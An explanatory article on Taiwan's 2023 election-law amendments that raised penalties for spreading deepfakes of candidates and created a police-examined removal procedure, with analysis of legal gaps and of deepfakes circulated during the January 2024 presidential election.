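# Taiwan's 2023 election-law amendments against deepfakes of candidates

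## How the amendments were drafted and passed

On 26 May 2023 Taiwan's legislature amended the country's two election laws to deal with deepfakes of candidates. A deepfake is computer-made or computer-altered audio or video in which a real person seems to say or do something they never said or did. The amendments raised the maximum prison sentence for spreading election falsehoods from five years to seven when the falsehood is a deepfake. They also created a removal procedure. A candidate can have the police examine a clip and, if the police find that it is a deepfake, can require broadcasters and online platforms to act on it within two days.

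According to the Presidential Office gazette (總統府, 2023), each of the two bills added, rewrote or deleted 57 articles, three of which contain the deepfake rules. As far as newspapers reported, legislators fought over lifetime bans on candidates with certain criminal convictions, not the deepfake rules.

### Two election laws and an older crime

The Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act (the Presidential Election Act) governs the election of the president and vice president, who run as a pair. The Public Officials Election and Recall Act (the Public Officials Election Act) covers all other elections, which are for the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's single-chamber parliament, and for local offices from city mayors and county magistrates down to village chiefs. Taiwan was due to elect both a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024, so both Acts would apply that day.

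Both laws also govern recalls, which are votes on removing an elected official before the term ends. Voters start the recall of a legislator or local official. One per cent of the electorate in the official's constituency must back the proposal, and a petition and then a vote follow. An official who loses the vote may not run for the same post in the same constituency for four years. Only the Legislative Yuan can propose the recall of a president, though the public votes on it. The deepfake rules apply to recalls as well as elections, and they protect both the leader of a recall proposal and the official it targets.

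Using a deepfake to defeat a candidate was already a crime in Taiwan before 2023, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under Article 104 of the Public Officials Election Act and Article 90 of the Presidential Election Act, a person commits the election falsehood offence by spreading rumours or untruths in order to get a candidate elected or defeated, if this is enough to harm the public or another person. The offence covers writing, pictures, sound recordings, video, speeches and any other means. The amendments lengthened the sentence for such deepfakes and changed what the candidate could do about the clip before any conviction.

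One weakness of the older offence was that it applied only close to an election. The Ministry of Justice's *2023公職人員選舉罷免法偵查要領彙編* (2023), a guide for prosecutors on election cases, records a disagreement over when the offence can first occur. A Supreme Court judgment from 2000 counted only acts within the official campaign period. According to the guide, prevailing practice counts acts from candidate registration, because waiting for the campaign period would let people act unpunished before it began. The guide applies this rule to an AI-generated photograph of an attack on the Pentagon, which the US Defense Department had exposed as fake. Had something similar happened in Taiwan before the 2024 elections, the offence could have applied only from registration, between 20 and 24 November 2023, about seven weeks before the vote. On this reading, a fake circulated in October fell outside the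 offence, though it might have been another crime.

### Sexual images and fraud

With the election amendments, the Legislative Yuan wrote deepfakes into criminal law for the third time in five months. The first change arose from a 2021 scandal in which police arrested a Taiwanese YouTuber for making and selling deepfake pornography of dozens of prominent women, including politicians. In response, the Cabinet approved draft changes to four laws on 10 March 2022, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves draft amendments to curb AI-powered deepfakes* (2022). The legislature passed the changes to the Criminal Code on 7 January 2023. Making or spreading a sexual deepfake of another person now carries up to five years in prison, or up to seven if done for profit, the Taipei Times reported.

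Huang Jie, a Kaohsiung city councillor, welcomed the law but told the paper that it lacked a mechanism for removing illegal images from internet platforms immediately. Less than five months later, the election amendments provided one, but only for people in an election or a recall.

The second law dealt with fraud. On 16 May 2023, ten days before voting on the election-law amendments, the legislature unanimously added fraud using computer-generated images or voices to the Criminal Code's list of aggravated frauds. Aggravated fraud carries one to seven years in prison and a fine of up to NT$1 million (about US$32,000 at the time). Officials quoted in the Taipei Times argued that AI-made material spreads easily and is increasingly hard to tell from the real thing, so scams using it would do society more harm than other scams.

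The legal scholar Patrick Huang, in *Annual Review of Substantive Criminal Law*, was not fully persuaded by that reasoning. He accepts that fraudsters can use deepfakes, but thinks the case for a heavier sentence should rest mainly on deepfakes' potential to reduce costs, and less on a belief that they put more people at risk of being cheated. His point about fraud also bears on the election law, because the legislature created the deepfake offence in the same way, by taking an existing crime and raising the sentence when the offender uses a particular technique.

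Neither Criminal Code provision did much to protect candidates. For example, a fake recording of a mayoral candidate admitting to a bribe, released a week before polling day, would not be sexual or cause anyone to lose money. The election falsehood offence would cover it, but a prosecution takes months and does not remove the recording while people are deciding how to vote.

### From the Interior Ministry to the gazette

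However, the bills were prompted by crime in local politics. Some candidates in the November 2022 local elections had criminal records, and voters in Miaoli County elected one of them, Zhong Dongjin, as magistrate. Zhong had served a prison sentence for a role in a homicide. Taiwan News linked the Cabinet's bills directly to his election.

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separateness from China, held the presidency under Tsai Ing-wen and a majority in the Legislative Yuan. Its main opponent was the Chinese Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP), founded in 2019, and the New Power Party were smaller opposition parties.

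On 8 December 2022 Premier Su Tseng-chang gave the Cabinet a week to produce its version of the amendments, which the Ministries of Justice and the Interior were to draft. The Taipei Times (2022) quoted the Cabinet's spokesman, Lo Ping-cheng, as saying the purpose was to answer public demand that people with such records stay out of the next national election. He did not mention deepfakes in that explanation.

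The Interior Ministry's drafts included provisions against deepfakes. The acting minister, Hua Ching-chun, went through the bills with DPP legislators just before the Cabinet took them up, and the Taipei Times reported that they included heavier penalties for distributing deepfake videos, on television or online, to sway an election or a recall. The paper added that police would be able to ask platforms to remove or correct such videos. Under the enacted law, the police only examine the video, and the candidate makes the demand. Either the clause changed along the way or the newspaper simplified it.

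The Cabinet approved the bills on 15 December (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet OKs draft amendments to bar ex-convicts from running in elections*, 2022). *EY backs drafts to limit crime influence* (Chung, 2022), the fullest English account of that day, covers the candidacy bans, new fines for parties and the advertising rules, but does not mention deepfakes. Most of the questions seem to have been about fairness to people who had served their time. Lo replied that taxi drivers, lawyers, judges and prosecutors faced similar limits.

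The next five months are harder to follow. Taiwan News (2023) reported that the DPP used its majority to pass the Tsai government's proposed version, which suggests that there were others, but it did not describe them or the committee stage.

On 26 May the Public Officials Election Act amendments passed their third and final reading by 56 votes to 30, with three abstentions. The legislature passed the Presidential Election Act amendments the same day; the Taipei Times gave no tally for those. Its report is the best guide to where the parties stood:

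- The KMT complained that the DPP had ignored opposition legislators' input, and called the passage proof of arrogant government.
- Jang Chyi-lu of the TPP warned of legislative overreach and urged the authorities to prepare for disputes over enforcement.
- Chiu Hsien-chih of the New Power Party objected in principle. In his view, crimes that do not affect the working of democratic government should not shut a person out of office for life.

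Some of the unease came from within the DPP. Chuang Jui-hsiung, a DPP legislator, pointed out that people can be convicted of money laundering for unwittingly letting someone else use their bank account, and called a lifetime ban in such cases "very strange". His colleague Kuan Bi-ling had raised a similar concern in December. Former president Chen Shui-bian, who had been convicted of money laundering and bribery, attacked the DPP's caucus whip for backing the bill. Chen's son, a DPP councillor in Kaohsiung, had begun a one-year sentence for money laundering the month before, and Taiwan News noted that the new rules would end his political career.

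Neither paper reports any of these people saying anything about deepfakes, and both left the deepfake clauses out of their accounts of the vote. That is only weak evidence that legislators didn't debate the clauses in committee or on the floor. Only the Legislative Yuan Gazette, the official record of proceedings, can show whether they did. The 30 votes against the amendments don't show what legislators thought of the clauses, because the opposition's stated reasons all concerned the candidacy bans. The unanimous vote on deepfake fraud ten days earlier makes it likely that few legislators opposed regulating deepfakes in principle, though a longer sentence for fraudsters is easier to agree on than a rule about political speech.

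President Tsai promulgated both Acts on 9 June 2023, seven months before the presidential election.

### The rest of the package

The candidacy bans are in Article 26 of each Act. The old Article 26 of the Public Officials Election Act permanently barred people convicted of rebellion, treason, corruption and certain vote-buying and election-interference crimes. The amended article added offences under the national security laws, organised crime, and a range of drug, firearms, money-laundering and aggravated fraud offences. It applies even where the court suspended the sentence. The official comparison of old and new text, *公職人員選舉罷免法部分條文修正草案條文對照表*, explains that people who had worked for hostile foreign forces, or had trafficked in drugs and guns, should not be able to keep gaining office through elections. It also explains an exception, based on a 2021 constitutional ruling on Indigenous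 culture, for Indigenous people whose only offence concerned home-made hunting guns or ammunition.

The list of offences that permanently bar a person from running does not include election falsehood, with or without a deepfake. A politician imprisoned for faking a rival's confession can therefore run again after serving the sentence, unless the court has also taken away their civil rights and not yet restored them. A conviction for buying votes does bring a permanent ban. The omission is a little odd, since the same package treated deepfakes as serious enough for seven years in prison, and it fits the impression that the deepfake rules and the candidacy bans had separate origins.

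The advertising rules are closer in purpose to the deepfake clauses and appear beside them in both Acts. Newspapers, broadcasters and online services may not run election or recall advertisements for clients from abroad, including mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, whether the client pays directly or through somebody else. They must check who the client is and keep the advertisement, with a record of its target audience, for four years. The fine for breaking these rules is between NT$200,000 and NT$10 million, or twice the price of the advertisement.

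The amendments also gave adults under legal guardianship the right to vote. The official comparison cites the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities as the basis for this change. The Presidential Office gazette also lists new offences of betting on election results and of faking a change of address in order to vote. Parties became liable to fines, up to NT$50 million in a presidential race, when their candidates commit certain election crimes.

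The legislature has since narrowed the candidacy bans. On 12 June 2026 the KMT and the TPP, by then able to outvote the DPP, passed a bill by 57 to 48 that again lets people with suspended sentences run, unless their crimes are among the major ones. It does the same for people whom the courts allow to do community service instead of going to prison. DPP legislators accused the two parties of tailoring the bill to the mayor of Hsinchu, Kao Hung-an, whom an appeal court had sentenced to six months for forgery, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature eases candidacy restrictions for some offenders* (2026). The KMT and the TPP denied it. The consolidated text of the Act, *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), shows that this amendment, promulgated on 1 July, changed only Article 26. The deepfake articles remained unchanged for the local elections that November.

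## The deepfake offence and the removal procedure

Both election laws contain the deepfake offence and the removal procedure in almost the same words. A candidate can use the procedure without waiting for a prosecutor or a court. Neither the amendment of July 2026 nor an earlier one to the Public Officials Election Act changed the offence or the procedure. According to the consolidated text of February 2025, the earlier amendment changed four articles on recalls (76, 79, 80 and 83) and added Article 98-2.

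### What a prosecutor must prove

The deepfake offence is an aggravated form of the election falsehood offence. A prosecutor must prove the elements of the older offence (intent to affect the result, an untruth and likely harm) and also that the accused distributed, broadcast or otherwise showed people a deepfake of a candidate, an official facing recall or the leader of a recall proposal.

The fullest official reading of these elements is *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a set of model answers by prosecutors at the Supreme Prosecutors Office's legal research centre (最高檢察署法學研究中心). The answers follow a 2008 Supreme Court judgment, which requires the untruth to be a deliberate fabrication. Someone who passes on a false story with reasonable grounds for believing it lacks the necessary intent, so a voter who forwards a convincing fake to relatives in good faith commits no crime.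 This defence is a problem for prosecutors because a better fake makes it more believable. The crime is spreading a deepfake, so making one is not enough.

Likely harm is easier to prove than actual harm. According to a 2020 judgment that the research centre cites, a danger of harm is enough, regardless of whether anyone was harmed or whether the candidate won, so prosecutors don't have to show that the clip changed any votes.

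The criminal articles do not define a deepfake, so the research centre borrows the definition from the removal articles, which cover false words or conduct of a real person, made by computer synthesis or other technology, that could make others believe they are real. A skilful splice made without AI could count under that definition. Genuine footage with a false caption would not, because the words and conduct are real, though the five-year offence might still apply.

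The research centre reads the required intent rather narrowly. Its example is Ferdinand Marcos Jr, who won the Philippine presidency in 2022 after claiming that his father's fortune was gold from legal clients. In the centre's view, a candidate who says such things to keep supporters is defending himself, not trying to defeat a rival, and so would not commit the offence in Taiwan. This seems inconsistent with the articles, which also cover an intent to get a candidate elected. If a candidate posted a deepfake of herself comforting flood victims she never visited, she would appear to commit the seven-year offence under the wording of the articles, but probably no offence under the centre's reasoning.

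### The sentence and the reason for it

If the offender acted for profit, the court increases the sentence by up to half, which raises the seven-year maximum for a deepfake to ten and a half years. It may also add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about US$64,000 to US$320,000 at the time). The Anti-Infiltration Act, a law against covert interference by hostile foreign powers, increases the sentence for election crimes by up to half when such a power directs or funds them, according to the Supreme Prosecutors Office's handbook of election law (2023).

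In the official comparison of old and new text, the drafters justified the extra two years by arguing that deepfakes are hard to tell from the truth, and so distort the public's judgement and cause confusion. They considered this more harmful than the traditional smear, in which a third party makes the false claim. The argument has some merit, because when a stranger says that a candidate took a bribe, listeners can ask who the stranger is and what they want, questions that don't arise when the candidate seems to admit it on video. But the drafters cited no evidence that voters believe deepfakes more readily than other lies, and the heavier sentence applies to any clip that could fool people, however crude or little watched.

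A conviction also has limited political consequences. Both Acts let courts annul a winner's election for vote-buying and several other listed crimes, but spreading falsehoods is not listed. A rival would have to persuade a court that the deepfake was an "other illegal method" of obstructing the campaign, which the Acts list alongside violence and threats. Parties are fined when their candidates are convicted of certain crimes, but the deepfake offence is not one of them.

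### How a candidate gets a clip taken down

The removal procedure is in Article 47-3 of the Presidential Election Act and Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election Act. Candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing recall and leaders of recall proposals can use it. Prospective candidates are people who have not yet registered but have an approved political-donation account once the election is announced. If they then fail to register, they can no longer use the procedure. For an election, the procedure is available from the day of the official announcement until the day before voting. For a recall, it becomes available when the authorities declare that the recall will go to a vote.

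The candidate first fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the clip. If the police find it is a deepfake, the candidate sends the finding to the broadcaster or online platform with a written request on the Central Election Commission's prescribed form. The election commission running the vote receives a copy, but the candidate does not need its approval.

The company then has two days to act. A broadcaster must stop showing the clip, while a platform or app must restrict access to it or remove it. Since restricting access is enough, a platform could probably comply by blocking the clip only in Taiwan.

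The Acts set no deadline for the police and leave the fee, the application procedure, the file formats and the contents of the police finding to a regulation by the Interior Ministry. The police examine the material, and the companies remove it. The two-day limit starts only when a company receives the candidate's request, so it covers just the last part of the wait. Some coverage missed this point. FTV News' *Investigation Bureau cracks down on deepfakes ahead of 2024 election* (2023) reported that the Investigation Bureau, the Ministry of Justice's investigative agency, had software for detecting deepfakes and removing them from the web within 48 hours.

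The company must also keep evidence for six months after receiving the request, or until three months after a final judgment if there is a lawsuit. This evidence includes the clip or web page, details of anyone who commissioned its publication, and records of network use. The drafters wanted investigators to be able to trace whoever spread the clip. Tracing them may still take time. According to the prosecutors' handbook, most of the social networks and messaging services where election falsehoods appear belong to foreign companies, and each handles data requests in its own way.

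A company that does not act on the clip within two days faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million and an order to comply by a new date. If it misses that date, the authorities can fine it repeatedly. The fine for failing to keep the records is lower, at NT$200,000 to NT$2 million or twice the price of the advertisement.

Ordinary voters cannot start this procedure. The research centre advises them to report a suspected deepfake to the Investigation Bureau or the Criminal Investigation Bureau, the national police's detective branch. If an examination confirms that the clip is a deepfake, the authorities can report it to the platform, which decides what to do under its own rules.

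### A late clip in January 2024

If a fake video of a presidential candidate announcing his withdrawal had appeared online in the week before the vote on Saturday 13 January 2024, whether it had to come down before people voted would have depended on how the two-day removal deadline was counted.

Article 5 of the Presidential Election Act applies the Administrative Procedure Act's rules for counting periods, which normally exclude the first day. However, the two-day deadline runs "from the day" the company receives the request, so a strict reader might count that day as the first. Weekends do not extend the deadline.

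| Platform receives the request | Deadline if that day does not count | Deadline if that day counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 January | Thursday 11 January | Wednesday 10 January |
| Wednesday 10 January | Friday 12 January | Thursday 11 January |
| Thursday 11 January | Saturday 13 January (polling day) | Friday 12 January |
| Friday 12 January | Sunday 14 January | Saturday 13 January (polling day) |

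If the deadline for removing a video falls on polling day, the platform has until midnight to take it down. The polls close at 4 p.m., so the platform could lawfully leave the video up until voting ends.

On the usual way of counting, the platform has to receive the request by Wednesday 10 January. If the police take a day to examine the video, the candidate has to find it and apply by Tuesday. If they take three days, the deadline is the previous Sunday. These limits are tight because prosecutors expected political disinformation to increase significantly between seven and three days before the vote, from 6 to 10 January, according to Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*. For a video released on the 10th, the candidate would need a police finding the same day. Platforms can act sooner than the law requires, and under their own rules they may not need a police finding.

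The person who posted the video could still face prosecution. However, the research centre treats the offence as possible only until the day before voting, although Article 90 sets no such limit. On that reading, someone who first posted the fake on the morning of 13 January, polling day, would escape the seven-year offence. They would still be liable for ordinary defamation and a fine for campaigning on polling day.

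### People and clips outside the rules

Prospective candidates can use the removal procedure, but the deepfake offence refers only to candidates, and in prevailing practice a person becomes a candidate on registering. In a presidential race, an independent can remain a prospective candidate for weeks, because independents have 45 days after the election announcement to collect signatures before they register. During that time, a prospective candidate can have a deepfake taken down, but prosecutors cannot use the seven-year offence against whoever spread it.

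An early fake appeared within months of the amendments. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's (台灣事實查核中心) *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023), some newsrooms received an emailed recording in mid-August 2023 in which Ko Wen-je, the TPP's chairman and presidential contender, seemed to disparage his DPP rival Lai Ching-te. Candidate registration was still three months away. Chien reported that prosecutors were investigating the case, and they had other laws they could use. The research centre lists defamation, forgery and misuse of personal data among the charges that may fit a deepfake, and a victim can also sue for damages.

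Another limit is that only the person whose voice or image is faked can apply for removal. Even if the same recording had appeared on a website in December, Lai, whom it attacked, would have had to rely on Ko, his opponent, to apply.

As the articles are worded, the deepfake offence and the right to have a deepfake removed apply only if the person depicted is standing for election. A faked endorsement by a former president, or a faked confession by a candidate's wife, could still be an election falsehood, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The research centre seems to have overlooked this limit. It cites an American clip from April 2023 in which Hillary Clinton appeared to praise Ron DeSantis, whom it describes as a Republican presidential candidate, and concludes that a similar case in Taiwan could bring up to seven years in prison. But Clinton was not running for anything,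 so the deepfake offence would not cover such a case.

Fakes that show no candidate fall outside the deepfake rules. The research centre says that the election falsehood offence would apply to the AI-generated photograph of an attack on the Pentagon only if the person spreading it meant to help or harm a candidate. Otherwise, prosecutors might charge the person with threatening the public, which carries up to two years in prison, or the authorities could impose up to three days' detention or a fine of NT$30,000 for spreading rumours that disturb public order.

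The Acts contain no separate power to block websites abroad. The drafters explained in the official comparison for the Presidential Election Act that Taiwan would follow its method for stopping scam calls from overseas, with internet access providers adding a clause to their standard contracts that allows them to cut off access. The research centre mentions another route, in which investigators ask the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet addresses, to help stop a site's name from resolving. Either method may work against a site that exists to spread fakes, but both are poorly suited to dealing with one video on a site that hosts millions.

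### Free speech and the police finding

The offence might cover some satire, though the definition offers some protection because a deepfake must be able to make others believe it is real. An obviously absurd video, such as one of a candidate singing on the moon, would not meet that test. Deadpan parody is harder to classify because some viewers will take it seriously, and the Acts do not specify how many people a clip must be able to fool or how attentive they must be. A clear label saying that AI made the clip ought to help its maker on this test, unless someone crops the label out.

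Satirists are better protected against conviction than against the removal of their clips. To convict, prosecutors must prove intent to affect the election result, a deliberate untruth and a danger of harm, whereas a candidate seeking removal needs only a police finding that the clip is a deepfake. For example, a critic might use a clone of a candidate's voice to put an embarrassing speech by that candidate into Hakka, one of Taiwan's main minority languages. Even if the translation were accurate, the police might well call the clip a deepfake because the candidate never spoke those words in Hakka. The critic would have a good defence in court but no obvious way to keep the clip online.

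The police who examine the clips answer to the Interior Ministry, and so to the government of the day, which usually has candidates of its own in the race. The procedure limits their role to examining clips that candidates bring to them, and they do not order anyone to remove anything. But their finding carries great weight, and the drafters stated that nobody can appeal against it. They considered it a notification of fact, not an administrative decision, so the usual remedies against official decisions do not apply. This affects both candidates who are told that a damaging clip is genuine and people who posted clips that are found to be fake.

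A platform that distrusted the police finding could refuse to remove the clip and then contest the fine, but it would have little reason to. Leaving the clip up could bring a fine of NT$10 million, possibly more than once, while the Acts set no penalty for removing something genuine. Requiring a police finding at least stops candidates from using the procedure on any footage they dislike. If the police are wrong, though, the person who posted the clip has no right under the Acts to be heard before it is removed, and there is no procedure for restoring it.

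## The January 2024 presidential and legislative elections

Three candidates ran for president on 13 January 2024: Vice-President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, Hou Yu-ih of the KMT and Ko Wen-je of the TPP. Terry Gou, founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had been running as an independent but withdrew in November. Fakes of Lai, Ko and Gou circulated, as did fakes of foreign politicians commenting on the race. The main accounts of these clips do not name a suspect or report a charge under the deepfake offence.

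### The Ko Wen-je recording

Newsrooms received the emailed recording in which Ko seemed to disparage Lai on 16 August 2023, with a title presenting it as the inside story of Lai's visit to the United States. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, the sender described the 58-second clip as Ko speaking at an internal TPP meeting in the first week of August. A voice like Ko's said in disjointed sentences that Lai had gone to America for an interview and that people could get 800 dollars each for turning out to support him. The supposed date of the meeting was odd, because Lai did not travel until the middle of the month.

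The TPP reported the recording to the Investigation Bureau the next day, according to Focus Taiwan's *TPP reports fake recording of comments by Ko to Investigation Bureau* (2023). The Bureau's Taipei office tested it with software from Reality Defender, an American deepfake-detection company. On 25 August the Bureau announced that the recording was very probably a deepfake. A prosecutor whom Chien quoted later in the campaign was more definite, saying the test had found that AI generated the recording.

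The August announcement was the more careful of the two, since detection software gives only a probability. 404 Media's *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate* reported that Reality Defender would not confirm who its clients were, and the outlet could not itself tell whether the recording was fake. Ko's denial and the muddled content support the Bureau's conclusion, but they don't show how the recording was made. When Chien wrote, investigators were still looking for the source and had not ruled out a foreign one.

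Ko probably could not have used the removal procedure at that point, because the election had apparently not been announced. Independents' 45 days for collecting signatures had to fit between the announcement and the start of registration on 20 November, so the announcement probably came in September or early October. The procedure would have been little use anyway while the recording was only an email attachment.

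A second recording may have appeared soon afterwards. Chiu Yi, a former KMT legislator, said members of the public had told him about an online clip, possibly made with AI, that discussed a joint ticket with Hou Yu-ih as Ko's running mate. Someone had deleted the clip by the time the FactCheck Center wrote about it.

### Fakes of Lai Ching-te

In November 2023, the KMT and the TPP were negotiating a joint ticket. Lai told reporters on the 16th that neither party represented mainstream opinion in Taiwan and that their candidates would not make a good combination. A 27-second YouTube video soon falsely showed him saying the opposite. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* describes the account that posted it as obscure, with no information about its owner.

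The Taiwan FactCheck Center compared the video with television footage of Lai's remarks. The maker had removed the word "not" from key sentences. The picture jumped at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, Lai's lips often failed to match the words, and the street noise was missing. Hsu Chih-chung, a statistician at National Cheng Kung University, thought the footage had been edited conventionally, not face-swapped. Two other specialists, Liao Yuan-fu and Wang Hsin-min, judged the voice to be synthetic, though Liao said he would need to analyze the sound frequencies to be completely certain.

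Wang pointed out that small changes to real footage can be harder to spot than a wholly invented speech, because most of the speaker's movements are natural. The definition in the Acts fits such fakes quite well, since prosecutors would not have to show that AI had produced every part of the clip.

On 24 November the Investigation Bureau announced that someone had altered the video with deepfake technology. It warned that spreading such clips of presidential candidates broke the Presidential Election Act, according to Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam* (2023). YouTube took the video down before it had spread widely. The FactCheck Center credits quick detection by the authorities but does not mention an application from Lai, so YouTube may have acted under its own rules.

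Two more fakes followed in December. On the 18th, a YouTube account with 25 subscribers posted a clip of Lai supposedly attacking his own party over shortages of masks and rapid tests during the pandemic. The speaker called himself "Lai Que-de", a pun on Lai's name that means "immoral Lai". The Taiwan FactCheck Center concluded that the voice was synthetic after consulting experts and using a detection service. It also thought the content was implausible, which could help a defendant argue that the clip would fool nobody.

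The other fake, posted on 22 December by a YouTube account called TrueTJL, accused Lai of having been an informant for the Investigation Bureau as a student. Its evidence was a supposed recording of Lin Chao-lun, a retired Bureau investigator. Lin said the voice was not his and filed a complaint on 25 December. According to a contributor to Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking service, the Bureau called the video AI-generated or deepfaked, traced an internet address to mainland China, passed the case to Taipei prosecutors and reported the video for removal.

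An address in China does not identify the person using it, and the Bureau said only that it could not rule out foreign involvement. The Bureau was also investigating an allegation about its own past, although Lin's denial separately supported its conclusion.

BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the Criminal Investigation Bureau had also found scam deepfakes of Lai and President Tsai Ing-wen recommending an investment that supposedly turned US$250 into US$20,000 a month. Officers noticed vocabulary typical of mainland China and used forensic software to confirm that the recommendations were fake. The makers apparently wanted money rather than votes, so the deepfake offence would probably not cover them, but a candidate could still use the removal procedure against a scam advertisement.

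### Fakes of people who were not candidates

In a video that appeared in late December, Rob Wittman, a Republican US congressman, seemed to endorse Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, traced its likely route from a private TikTok account to Reddit, Facebook and PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. Some Facebook users presented it as the first time the United States had taken sides in the election.

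The FactCheck Center found the original video, a 2022 interview with a Washington television station in which Wittman discussed sanctions on Russia. Somebody had dubbed a new voice over it. The voice did not sound much like Wittman's and the lip movements sometimes did not match, but few Taiwanese viewers knew what he sounded like. The clip could also have harmed Lai if voters thought his campaign had faked American support, so its content does not reliably indicate who made it.

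A fake video of China's leader, Xi Jinping, shows how a joke can become disinformation. The video, which circulated on TikTok from December, appeared to show Xi telling Taiwanese people to cherish their right to vote and not to make a mess of it. An account that regularly mocked Xi was among the first to post it and labelled it as mockery. Other users then added text presenting it as a message of goodwill and support for the KMT and TPP candidates. The FactCheck Center matched the images to 2018 news footage and found a thin line across Xi's forehead where someone had altered the face.

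On polling day, audio recordings appeared in which Terry Gou seemed to endorse one of the remaining presidential candidates. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) attributes them to Storm-1376, the company's name for a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party and also known as Spamouflage. A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated a few days earlier, and Gou's campaign had denounced it and promised legal action.

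Microsoft describes the audio as probably AI-generated because Gou never made the statement. That is good evidence that the endorsement was false, but weaker evidence that AI was used, since a human impressionist could have recorded the audio. YouTube acted before many people had seen the videos. Microsoft said this campaign was the first time it had seen a state-linked group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

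### Whom the deepfake rules covered

The rules covered fewer of these people than one might assume from the publicity. In the table, people count as candidates once they register, which is the prevailing view.

| Person imitated | Status at the time | Deepfake offence | Removal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko, August 2023 | Not yet registered | Not available | Probably not yet open |
| Lai, alliance video in November | Registration under way | Available for sharing after he registered | Available if he had registered or had an approved donation account |
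| Lai, "immoral Lai" clip in December | Candidate | Available if the clip could fool people | Available |
| Lin, December | Retired investigator | Not available | Not available |
| Xi and Wittman, December | Foreign politicians | Not available | Not available |
| Gou, 13 January 2024 | Withdrawn from the race | Not available | Not available |

The informant video attacked Lai, but the Acts gave him no right to have it removed because the voice at its centre was Lin's. Prosecutors could still have considered the older election falsehood offence for the Lin and Wittman clips. The Gou recordings appeared on polling day, which the research centre's reading treats as too late even for that offence.

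Some organised campaigns used AI videos with invented presenters. These videos were not deepfakes under the Acts because they did not imitate real people. In one, the presenter repeated old rumours that Lai had mistresses and children with them. Li reports that the FactCheck Center found 101 accounts posting, sharing or commenting on it, 98 of which had published their first posts between September and December 2022. Just before the vote, other artificial presenters read out a "secret history" of President Tsai. The Investigation Bureau noted that Facebook pages run from countries including Cambodia and Myanmar had helped spread those videos.

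### Official counts and removal requests

Prosecutors prepared for more deepfakes than they publicly reported finding. In November, Prosecutor-General Hsing Tai-chao said his office had told district prosecutors across the country to form task forces to deal with AI-generated falsehoods. The Investigation Bureau and the Criminal Investigation Bureau planned round-the-clock monitoring for the last days of the campaign. Informants could earn up to NT$20 million (about US$640,000) for reporting election interference.

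The published totals mix deepfakes with other matters. Shortly before the vote, Chien and Chin reported 2,938 alleged cases in *Prosecutor reveals election interference*, a figure that included gambling and subsidised trips for voters as well as disinformation. In December, the Supreme Prosecutors' Office said that gambling cases had risen more than sixfold compared with the same point in the 2020 campaign and that nine people were in detention. Its only comment on false information was that the authorities were watching closely.

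According to its published figures, the Central Election Commission had reported 105 items to TikTok by 22 January. TikTok had removed 54 of them (TVBS News, *Taiwan’s CEC battles misinformation on TikTok*, 2024), and the other 51 were still under review (Taipei Times, 2024). The commission made ten of the reports before the election and 95 afterwards, when the removal procedure was no longer available.

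These reports concerned false or misleading election content in general. Much of what circulated about the voting was not AI-made. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* describes real polling-station footage taken out of context, and a video that combined separate counting scenes to make staff appear to be adding votes. A clip like that harms trust in the election, but it does not show a candidate saying something they never said.

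TikTok's *2024 Taiwan Election Insights* (2024) gives larger numbers. The company removed 82 videos while working with the commission between 15 December and 24 January. Between 14 October and 14 January, it removed 478 videos under its rules on elections and civic life and another 944 for misinformation. It did not say how many were deepfakes. TikTok also had a direct reporting channel with the National Police Agency. It assessed the commission's reports under its own policies, a separate process from the amendments' requirement to act on a candidate's request within two days.

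The Taipei Times wrote that the government could ask platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates, but that right belonged to the candidates, as the commission's vice-chairman, Chen Chao-chien, told reporters. None of these official or company figures shows how many candidates applied to the police, how many findings the police issued or how many requests reached platforms. Candidates may have rarely used the procedure, or used it without publicity.

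The Investigation Bureau's announcements do not fill the gap, because the Bureau is not part of the police and a candidate apparently could not base a removal request on its finding. This may have mattered little, since YouTube acted quickly on both the Lai alliance video and the Gou recordings. Both cases suggest that a platform's willingness to cooperate was at least as important as the threat of a fine.

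The accounts of the individual clips report no conviction under Article 90(2) of the Presidential Election Act or Article 104(2) of the Public Officials Election Act, which contain the deepfake offence. But many of these accounts date from the campaign or the weeks after it, so court records would be a better guide to whether a case followed.

### A prosecution after 31 months

A case about an ordinary forgery from the same campaign shows how slow prosecutions can be. On 10 January 2024 Hou Han-ting, a Taipei city councillor from the small, pro-unification New Party who was also running for the legislature, presented what appeared to be a DPP strategy document at a press conference he streamed on Facebook. The document described a plan to portray Ko and leading KMT politicians as fellow travellers of the Chinese Communist Party. Hou Han-ting used it to accuse the DPP of using state institutions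 against its opponents.

Taipei prosecutors indicted Hou Han-ting (侯漢廷) on 21 August 2026. *快訊／侯漢廷涉3罪起訴！假文件見獵心喜...亂爆國家機器介選* (劉, 2026) reports charges of spreading falsehoods under both election laws and of using a forged private document. The allegation concerned a written document, and the reported charges do not include the deepfake offence.

Prosecutors established that the DPP had no such strategy group. The document had come from Chiu Yi, the former legislator who had earlier publicised the alleged recording about a joint ticket. Chiu testified that he had warned Hou Han-ting it might be forged, partly because some of its vocabulary was not Taiwanese. Hou Han-ting said he had checked it with Kuo Cheng-liang, a politician who used to work for the DPP. After reading their messages, prosecutors concluded that Hou Han-ting had contacted Kuo only after the press conference. ETtoday reported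 that Hou Han-ting would plead not guilty.

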